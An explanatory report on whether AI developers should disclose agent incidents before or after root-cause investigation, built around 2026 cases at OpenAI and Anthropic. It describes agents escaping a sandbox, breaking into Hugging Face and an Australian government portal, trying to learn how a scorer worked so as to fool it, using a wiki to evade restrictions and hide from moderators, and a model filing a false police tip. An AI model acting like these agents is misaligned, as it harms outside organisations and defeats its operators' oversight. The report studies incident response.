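# Disclosing AI incidents before or after the root cause is known

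## What is an AI incident, and which steps follow it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts in ways its operator did not authorise. The system's developer often holds the best evidence of what happened, and it has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and how much it must understand first. It can share the basic facts immediately and correct them later, or it can first complete a root-cause investigation to establish what happened and why, then give one account that it expects to remain accurate.

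Developers faced that choice repeatedly in 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of AI agents doing something unauthorised during training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security-company executive. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own by browsing, running code or operating other software. About half of the cases reached an outside party. In one of these, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

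### Near misses and control incidents

A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. For example, it is a near miss if a tester finds, before a run starts, that a supposedly sealed test machine has a live internet connection. It would be an incident if the run went ahead and the agent used the connection to enter someone's server. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that near misses are worth recording because a collection of them can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows only what failed once.

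Official American definitions followed on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the operator's means of human oversight. The incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

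"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident. The TechRadar article calls this exclusion a blind spot for the affected companies, which suffer the same damage whether or not the agent was instructed. Such a case is still an AI incident in the broad sense, since an AI system did the harm.

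The agencies distinguish their new category, a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from the older category of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its data is the target. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to, its developer has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. But a control incident doesn't have to compromise a computer. An agent can also make unauthorised payments, move physical machinery or contact strangers, and Hoefer adds the case of an Anthropic model that filed incomplete visa applications on a live government site.

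NIST had proposed a similar division in slides for a workshop in May, separating incidents where AI is the object of an attack from those where AI is the subject, meaning that its misuse or malfunction does harm. NIST may now add this division to its main incident-response standard. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

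The distinction matters for the timing of disclosure because it affects who holds the evidence. A company whose network is attacked has its own logs of the intrusion. When an agent misbehaves, whoever ran it has the fullest record, the transcript of its actions, and the outsider may have only an odd web request. Outsiders sometimes notice first. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, caught the July break-in by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did, according to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a reposted commentary. In many other cases, outsiders learn of the incident only if the developer chooses to tell them.

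### Six dates, and what "delay" measures

The course of a case runs through six dates:

1. **Occurrence:** the AI system does the thing.
2. **Detection:** somebody notices.
3. **Confirmation:** the developer establishes that its own system was responsible.
4. **Notice:** the developer tells the affected parties, meaning the people or organisations whose systems, data or interests the incident touched.
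5. **Public statement:** the developer or someone else publishes.
6. **Final report:** the developer gives its settled account of the causes.

The order of these steps can vary. An affected party may detect an intrusion and disclose it publicly before anyone knows whose agent was involved, and there may never be a final report.

Six dates make fifteen possible intervals, and writers use "delay" for several of them. Hoefer finds "at least three different clocks" in the false police tip case described below. The TechRadar article gives 72 days for Philadelphia, 84 days for Australia and roughly four months for Google, whose Gemini model broke into three companies in May. The first figure runs from occurrence to detection, the second from occurrence to notice, and the third from occurrence to public confirmation. Mixing them does no harm there, because the author's point is how long companies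 should keep their logs, but the figures would mislead if used to rank how promptly the three developers disclosed their incidents.

Fischer and Presta give shorter periods for two of the same cases, a month for Australia and nearly two months for Google. They count the Australian month from OpenAI's discovery of the breach, while TechRadar counts from the breach itself. Their Google period, counted back from the first press report on 18 September, would begin in late July, well after the break-ins.

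The developer spends only part of this time investigating. Between occurrence and detection, it does not yet know about the incident, and the length of that interval depends on how well it monitors its systems. Between detection and confirmation, it is answering the narrow question of whether the system was its own. Root-cause work can begin at detection and continue until the final report, so it can overlap with every step in between. The days between confirmation and notice are the hardest for outsiders to interpret. The developer may spend them on root-cause work, legal review or finding the right person to call, and two dates in a press release do not show which.

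Detection can easily be the longest step. At the end of July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that this case had gone undetected for roughly three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. This objection concerns monitoring, and a disclosure deadline that starts at detection would not have shortened those three months.

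### The Philadelphia police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia Police Department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of the pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page didn't describe a perpetrator.

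Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not tell the model to stay away from forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, *Investigating unintended model actions*. Whether the event meets the federal definition of a control incident therefore depends on the meaning of "significant" and "implicit", though an operator is unlikely to say it had authorised a false witness statement.

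The incident did little damage. According to the police department's statement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, a spam filter caught the tip, investigators never saw it, and the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Most of the dates also come from that statement.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since occurrence |
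|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 18 July | 0 |
| Detection | 28 September | 72 |
| Confirmation | 28 September at the earliest, 8 October at the latest | 72 to 82 |
| Notice to the police | 7 October (police) or 8 October (Anthropic) | 81 or 82 |
| Public statement | 9 October | 83 |
| Final report | Open: Anthropic called its view on 9 October subject to change | – |

The police said the notice came on 7 October and a meeting followed the next day. In a note at the end of its report, Anthropic dated the notice to 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Anthropic may have used the date of the meeting.

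The detection date has a different weakness, which is that the date that matters most for judging Anthropic's candour comes from Anthropic. The company gave the police the date of 28 September. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House also spoke of a discovery in late September, but was relying on what Anthropic had told it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, responded to the disclosures by calling for independent verification of AI systems, and it would be sensible to include detection dates in that.

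If the date is right, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. If it had called the police within an hour of finding out, they would have learned of it about nine days sooner. The department complained of a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting", which covers both intervals, but some news outlets treated the whole delay as a delay in reporting. TRT Haber, the Turkish state broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had hidden the matter for more than two months before informing the police. Freedom Bunker wrote in its headline that the model's maker took 81 days to mention the tip, although the article itself correctly divides the period into 72 days and nine. Anthropic could not have concealed the tip from the police before knowing about it, so the published dates allow for at most nine or ten days of concealment.

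It is less clear what Anthropic did during those days. A "technical review" could mean confirming that Claude sent the tip or working out why it did. The company was also preparing to disclose a batch of other cases in the same report. By 9 October it had a tentative explanation, that the model appeared to have been producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic gave notice while still saying that its view of the cases "may change with further analysis".

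### Who can use partial facts

Anthropic contacted the White House on 9 October, two days after it contacted the police, according to the police department's dates. The public heard the same day, first from a police press release that morning and then from Anthropic. The police, the White House and the public had quite different uses for the news.

Affected parties need very little information to act. If the tip had reached a detective, the department would have needed to know which submission it was, that a machine had made it up, and whether there were more, so that it could discard the tip and look for others like it. The detective would not have needed to know why the model wrote it. After a break-in, the organisation can change its passwords and examine its logs. A delay of days can matter because companies delete old logs on a schedule. The federal agencies recommend notifying even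 third parties that were not the agent's final target, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Other operators, meaning developers, evaluators and users of AI systems who may have the same weakness, need enough information to know where to look. OpenAI disclosed its break-in on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on 23 July, according to the chronology in the Casar letter, and published the three cases it had found a week later. It said the post reflected its current understanding, promised to update it if details changed, and encouraged other laboratories to run similar reviews. Such a review can start from a description of the failure, before the explanation is complete. However, a wrong first description could send other companies looking in the wrong place.

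NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority, such as a regulator. An authority with partial facts can ask whether the activity has stopped, have evidence preserved, and compare reports from several developers. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force relayed information of this kind on 9 October, saying that the events were in the past, the activity had ceased, and nothing similar was under way. A regulator does need to know the cause to decide who was at fault or which rule to change.

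The public can do least with an incomplete account. People whose safety or data is at stake count as affected parties and can take precautions, while everyone else can mainly judge the developer. That judgement is useful because outside scrutiny gives a company a reason to look harder for its own failures, but errors in an early account are hard to retract. A public statement can also expose people who have not yet fixed a weakness. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had interacted with, citing security and the organisations' requests.

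A developer cannot disclose an incident before detecting it, and if it discloses before confirming that its own system was responsible, it may be warning people about someone else's system. Once it has confirmed this, it can either send a preliminary notice, a first report that states the known facts and marks what is not yet known, or wait until it understands the cause. It can tell some audiences earlier than others, so the question is which ones should hear before the cause is known.

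## How did early and late notice play out at OpenAI?

OpenAI had to decide when to disclose an incident three times in the summer of 2026, and it handled each case differently. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted the company one day after its own security alert and published preliminary findings the next day. In June one of its agents had entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had the case on file by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September. From May to July other agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. OpenAI disclosed this only after outside researchers had published it.

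| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian time) | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 11–13 July | 19 June | 24 May to 2 July, after a first attempt on 11 May |
| Detection | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | By 12 August | The wiki's moderator on 2 June, OpenAI on an unknown date |
| Confirmation | 20 July | By 12 August | Unknown |
| Notice to the affected party | 20 July | 10 September | None reported |
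| Public statement | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | The prime minister on 24 September, OpenAI on 28 September | Researchers and Reuters on 4 September, OpenAI by 7 September |
| Final report | 26 August | Open | None reported |

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. They got out by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI ran inside the environment. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's staff stopped the activity and disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

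OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the break-in had exposed its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but the staff who investigated saw no connection with the break-in. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again so it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account. OpenAI concluded only then that its agents had probably carried out the break-in.

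The warning therefore came before the confirmation and led to it. The risk of a false alarm was low, because stolen credentials need replacing no matter who took them.

OpenAI published its first account the next day. In that post, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary, said it was sharing them to help defenders, and promised a technical report. It added to and corrected the account over the following five weeks in an update on 28 July, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and the technical report.

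| Subject | First account, 21 July | Later account | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | The second was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | 28 July |
| Affected parties | Hugging Face only | The agents had also used accounts on four other services | 28 July |
| Flawed software | Product unnamed | OpenAI named the product | 28 July |
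| OpenAI's own systems | Agents moved through the research environment to reach the internet | Agents later took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets | By 26 August |
| Scale | No count of agents | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack | 26 August |
| Motive | The agents wanted the test's solutions | They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | 26 August |
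| Earlier warning signs | None mentioned | Staff had seen signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | 26 August |

Most of these entries are omissions. OpenAI deliberately left out the product's name while the manufacturer, JFrog, worked on a fix. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure: the people who can repair a flaw hear about it before the public does. The description of the second model was closer to an error, since "pre-release" suggested that customers would soon be using it. OpenAI corrected the description within a week.

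None of the corrections appears to have hurt anyone. Modal Labs, a cloud company, came closest to being harmed, through a mistake by Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reports that Hugging Face amended its blog post on 29 July to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal. The agents had exploited an unprotected application that a Modal customer was running on its platform. Hugging Face had published its 23-page technical timeline two days earlier, after about two weeks of forensic work, so the misunderstanding about Modal can't be blamed on a rushed first notice.

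Leaving out affected parties could have been more serious. For a week, anyone reading OpenAI's post would have thought that Hugging Face was the only outside company involved. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", so some owners may have heard privately before then, but it gave no dates. The correction also took time to spread. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), from Thailand's national cyber-response team, ThaiCERT, relayed the longer list three days after OpenAI published it.

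### Why the agents did it

The models' motive, the part of the story closest to a root cause, took longest to establish. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its models had targeted Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Five weeks later a separate investigation reached a different view. OpenAI had invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior.

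ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting to communicate, but that they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for a general method of fooling the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort and, according to the report, "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

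The agents were wrong about the scorer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published on 26 August alongside its longer technical report, states that OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag. Breaking into another company therefore did not raise their scores. The summary agrees with METR that most agents already had the correct flag, but the technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Even on the day of the final report, OpenAI's own documents gave slightly different reasons for the attack.

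This made no practical difference to Hugging Face, which had to replace the same credentials and repair the same servers whichever account was right. It matters more to another laboratory designing a hacking test, which would secure its answer keys if it believed the first account, whereas METR's finding points to the impossible tasks. OpenAI calculated that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

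The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and their understanding of events changed during that time. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they complained in a second draft that the record was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to roughly 1,300. Until the third visit, they thought the name of a leading agent referred to a phase of the agents' project. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The investigators called their answers to OpenAI's seven questions "preliminary".

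OpenAI also controlled the terms. It set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the takeover of its own research cluster. It could remove any non-public information, although the investigators said it took out nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting.

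Critics thought that this fell short of an independent inquiry. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who said that groups like METR depend on laboratories' goodwill for continued access. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. The criticism is strongest on questions outside the investigation's scope, above all why OpenAI missed the early signs. But the investigators contradicted OpenAI's public account of the agents' motives, which counts in favour of their independence on that point.

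### The warnings inside OpenAI

Finally, the first account left out how OpenAI had handled earlier signals. On 21 July the company wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. It disclosed the earlier signals on 26 August. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages, and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

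On 5 July another alert led responders to an administrator-level compromise of a shared software service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* identifies this sequence as the report's main disclosure.

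The most damaging delay may therefore have been inside the company. Somebody at OpenAI had partial facts in late May, but no explanation, and those facts did not reach the people who restarted the tests in July. OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though the technical report says "could have". Important signals are easy to pick out afterwards, and a research organisation of that size must produce many odd observations that come to nothing.

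OpenAI's documents don't show whether it left these signals out of its first account or had not yet connected them. Either way, for five weeks the public had a more favourable picture of OpenAI than the evidence supported. An early public statement can be accurate in every sentence and still favour its author, and in this case only the full investigation corrected the picture.

### The Medicare statistics portal

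The agent that entered the Australian portal was doing ordinary research into how much government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had difficulty getting the figures, it took unauthorised steps to reach material the portal did not publish, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

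The fullest chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the case. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, and nobody noticed for nearly two months.

OpenAI found the breach after the Hugging Face case prompted it to review its old training and test runs. By early October, the review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day, Information Age reported from a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later.

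At that hearing, on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited those 29 days because it wanted to "understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the affected parties. He called the response "not good enough" and told the committee that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, remarked on the absence of Sam Altman, the chief executive.

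Kwon's explanation would be more persuasive if the email had shown what OpenAI gained from the extra month. In the passages that Information Age quotes, OpenAI's security team described how the model had got the server to carry out its instructions and what it had read. The team also said it had no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and it offered a briefing. The quoted passages don't explain why the model did it. From 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI knew that a government website had a hole that anyone might use, but the website's owner didn't know. Working out which files an agent opened does take time, particularly when the same team has billions of runs to search, but the agency could have begun closing the hole while OpenAI checked the rest.

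The email also seems to have been wrong to report no sign of access to credentials. By 28 September, when it published its apology, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to Anews. The two texts may use "credentials" in different senses, or OpenAI may have learned more in the 18 days between them. But for an agency deciding whether to change its passwords, this is about the worst detail to get wrong. A preliminary notice in August that listed credentials as "not yet checked" would have served Services Australia better than the September email did.

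The list of affected sites was also incomplete. OpenAI's apology covered four Australian government organisations, but by the hearing eight days later, the company had confirmed access to data in at least five government websites.

### Nine days to the Prime Minister's office

OpenAI's email describing a "security vulnerability" arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, in an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later, during a routine sweep on Friday afternoon, and began to triage it. On Monday the team started checking whether the vulnerability was real, and its head gave other technology executives an early warning. The team confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September.

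The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email, on about 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September. In the meantime, government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

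OpenAI caused part of this delay. It reported a break-in to a public inbox meant for bug reports, and it worded the message like one. It could have telephoned a minister. Kwon told the committee that the company should also have used "all the right channels".

Services Australia then acted much as OpenAI had, on a smaller scale, checking the facts before passing them to senior levels. The exception was the heads-up on Monday, when the technology executives heard about a possible flaw before anyone had confirmed it. If the national cyber agencies had received a similar note at the same time, they could have helped with the checking. Australia's signals intelligence agency did later help with the forensic investigation.

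OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its 28 September post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), but said little about its cause. The company wrote that it "should have handled our response better" and promised technical help for the affected agencies and a task force with independent experts. At the October hearing, OpenAI welcomed the idea of a compulsory reporting law, which the government was then considering.

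Anthropic appeared before the same committee that day. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and would report any such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner", though a regulator would want a specific number of days in writing. By Anthropic's own dates, it had known for eight days about the false tip to the Philadelphia police and had not yet told them.

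### The German wiki

DseWiki lets anyone edit its pages. OpenAI's agents first tried to write on a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak, a technology news site that drew on the researchers' report. A chronology by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, covers the later events. On 2 June a moderator noticed what looked like spam and deleted it. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and when they realised the moderator was removing pages in alphabetical order, they created backups with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

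Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, members of Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, found the pages in late August while searching the web for traces of AI agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) puts their count at more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages from agents using 3,700 names. About half of the account names pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The agents were swapping test answers and advice on evading restrictions and hiding their activity from people.

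The researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs, so they relied on indirect evidence. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and people linked to OpenAI had visited the wiki. According to Nolan, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after such visits. If somebody at OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, at least one person there knew 74 days before the public did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident only "weeks" before September. Both accounts could be true if an engineer stopped the run in June and the news went no further, as happened with the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story but did not say what it had known or when.

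OpenAI gave reasons for not having disclosed the case. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in that incident report. In a later statement, OpenAI called the episode misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and said it was similar to cases the company had already disclosed. OpenAI added that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and said it was developing its own reporting framework.

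None of these reasons is that the investigation was unfinished. OpenAI seems to have decided that the episode was not the sort of thing one reports. That decision concerns what counts as reportable, and has little to do with whether a company should investigate before it discloses. Four people told Reuters that efforts inside the company to look more widely at such behaviour had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

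The argument from similarity has some force for other laboratories, which by late August could read at length about agents setting up message boards. It doesn't apply to the wiki, whose moderator had spent part of June deleting pages that kept coming back and couldn't have learned where they came from by reading a report about Hugging Face. The lack of a standard might explain why OpenAI issued no public statement, but OpenAI could have emailed the wiki without one.

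It is debatable how badly the wiki needed that email. The agents had stopped by 2 July, so if OpenAI's officials first heard in August, the most urgent moment had passed. A notice would still have given the moderator a reason to check for tampering. The researchers found attempts at tampering, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered attempted hacking, though OpenAI disputed that.

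Other people then uncovered further details piece by piece. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding new sites within hours of the first report, and Fortune (2026) counted 12 within five days. Researchers believed that OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web, and that they were a separate group from the Hugging Face attackers. US Representative Pat Ryan wrote that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the July break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but did not say when.

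### What decided the timing

How much OpenAI understood does not explain when it disclosed incidents. It notified Hugging Face fastest, one day into the investigation, though it knew less about that case than any other. It studied the Medicare breach for about a month before sending a notice, which still left out the cause.

What other people already knew explains the timing better. Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and its investigators had one of OpenAI's server names in their evidence. They would probably have traced it before long, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for a month. By contrast, Services Australia had noticed nothing, and the wiki's moderator had seen only spam. OpenAI had more freedom over what to publish on 21 July than over the timing. It could have admitted responsibility in two sentences and kept everything else for August. Instead, it published a provisional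 account with details, and that choice is the part of the case that can count as evidence about early disclosure.

Severity could explain the pattern just as well, though, since the attack on Hugging Face was by far the most serious of the three events and the wiki was arguably the mildest. Three cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

A smaller episode suggests that habit matters too. On 6 July, one day after discovering the compromise and before anyone outside had complained, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that its agents had exploited in JFrog's software. OpenAI was following security teams' established routine for reporting flaws to the manufacturer, but it had no such routine for telling a stranger that an agent had been inside their system. The email to Services Australia reads like an attempt to use the flaw-reporting routine for a different kind of event.

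These cases give little support for making affected parties wait for a more accurate notice. OpenAI's hurried public account needed several corrections, most of them additions, but its slower notice to Services Australia apparently also contained a mistake, about credentials. The long investigation was worth doing, because without it nobody outside OpenAI would know about the impossible tasks or the warnings the company missed. Nothing in the record suggests that Hugging Face would have been better off waiting until 26 August to hear from OpenAI.

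Kwon's conclusion that partial information is better deserves some caution, because he gave it to a parliamentary committee whose chair had called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and it would have been hard to say anything else. OpenAI's behaviour since then would be a better guide. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, but it has not published when it discovered each case and when it told the organisation concerned. Those dates would show whether 29 days was an exception.

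## What are the reasons to finish the investigation first?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended waiting on 25 September 2026, while his company was disclosing one incident after another. He wrote on X that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked, but was trying to balance its wish for transparency against the need for "a clear understanding from petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Lawyers who advise hacked companies often agree. *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of a new American disclosure rule by the law firm Debevoise, recommends caution "before rushing to disclose early in the course of an incident investigation".

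The six reasons for this advice apply to different audiences. A good reason not to publish may not justify withholding the incident from the organisation whose server an agent entered.

### Early accounts are often wrong

Breach investigators form theories quickly and drop many of them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. The lawyers often remarked that investigators' first hypotheses turned out to be wrong once all the evidence was in. In one case, a chief executive heard that hackers had compromised the IT director's computer and immediately concluded that they had got in that way, but timestamps later showed that the break-in had begun earlier.

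A wrong theory about causes is also hard to retract. In an experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint, though they were more likely to drop that explanation if the correction supplied another cause.

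The best figures on how often companies revise early reports come from filings under American securities law. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The law firm Debevoise found that 26 companies had filed such a report by the end of 2024, and that 13 of them later amended it. In a wider count, another law firm, Paul Hastings, covered 75 disclosures by 48 companies and found that 42 per cent of the companies filed an update, as Jenkins (2024) reports in *Cyber Disclosure*.

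Nearly half of these companies therefore amended their first report, mostly to add missing information once it became available, as the rule requires, rather than to correct errors. Nine companies used an amendment to describe the data that the hackers had taken or sought. Debevoise mentions only one outright reversal, by a company that had blamed a foreign state and later blamed a criminal group. Two more companies reported a material impact only in an amendment, but Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found no amendment that confirmed a material impact, possibly because it counted only financial effects.

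Victim counts tend to rise after the first announcement. Nextgov's *Yahoo and Equifax Just Proved that You Can Never Trust the First* (2017) describes this pattern across large breaches. The size of the increase varies widely. Yahoo's total ended at three billion, while Equifax, a credit-reporting company, went from 143 million to 145.5 million people, according to Duo. Few Equifax customers would have acted differently on the second figure, which was less than 2 per cent higher.

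All these companies had been hacked and had to reconstruct what a stranger had done. An AI developer usually has a transcript of its agent's actions, so its first account of what happened could be more reliable than theirs, though its account of why it happened may be no better.

False reassurance is the most harmful error. On 25 January 2021 the bank Flagstar stated that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the disclosure rules, the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' names, account numbers and social security numbers. Flagstar corrected the statement two weeks later, and in December 2024 it agreed to pay $3.5 million without admitting the SEC's findings. A longer investigation would not have prevented the false statement, because by the SEC's account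 Flagstar already knew about the theft.

The risk of error is a stronger reason to delay a public statement than to delay telling anyone else, because strangers repeat the statement and rarely see the correction. It is also some reason for care in telling other operators, since a mistake may lead them to search in the wrong place. Errors matter less with a regulator, which can file a correction with the original. Affected parties can tolerate most mistakes, but not an unfounded all-clear, such as the one about credentials in the Medicare email. A developer can avoid much of this risk by marking what it has not checked and leaving out its theory of the cause.

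Early reports also often contain very little information. In the Paul Hastings count, companies described the material impact of fewer than 10 per cent of incidents.

### Flaws that are still open

Announcing that an agent escaped through a particular product tells attackers which product to study. The danger lasts until the manufacturer has released a patch and its customers have installed it. If the weakness lies in how a model behaves, there may be no patch to install, and the developer would have to retrain the model or build new controls around it. Other companies' models may also behave the same way, so a detailed description of the method could remain useful to attackers for months.

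But this is a reason against publishing, not against a private warning. The owner of a system can't fix a flaw they don't know about, and Services Australia's portal stayed exposed during the 29 days that OpenAI spent gathering facts. Even a public notice can omit the method. CyberScoop points out that American securities rules do not require technical details that could hinder a repair.

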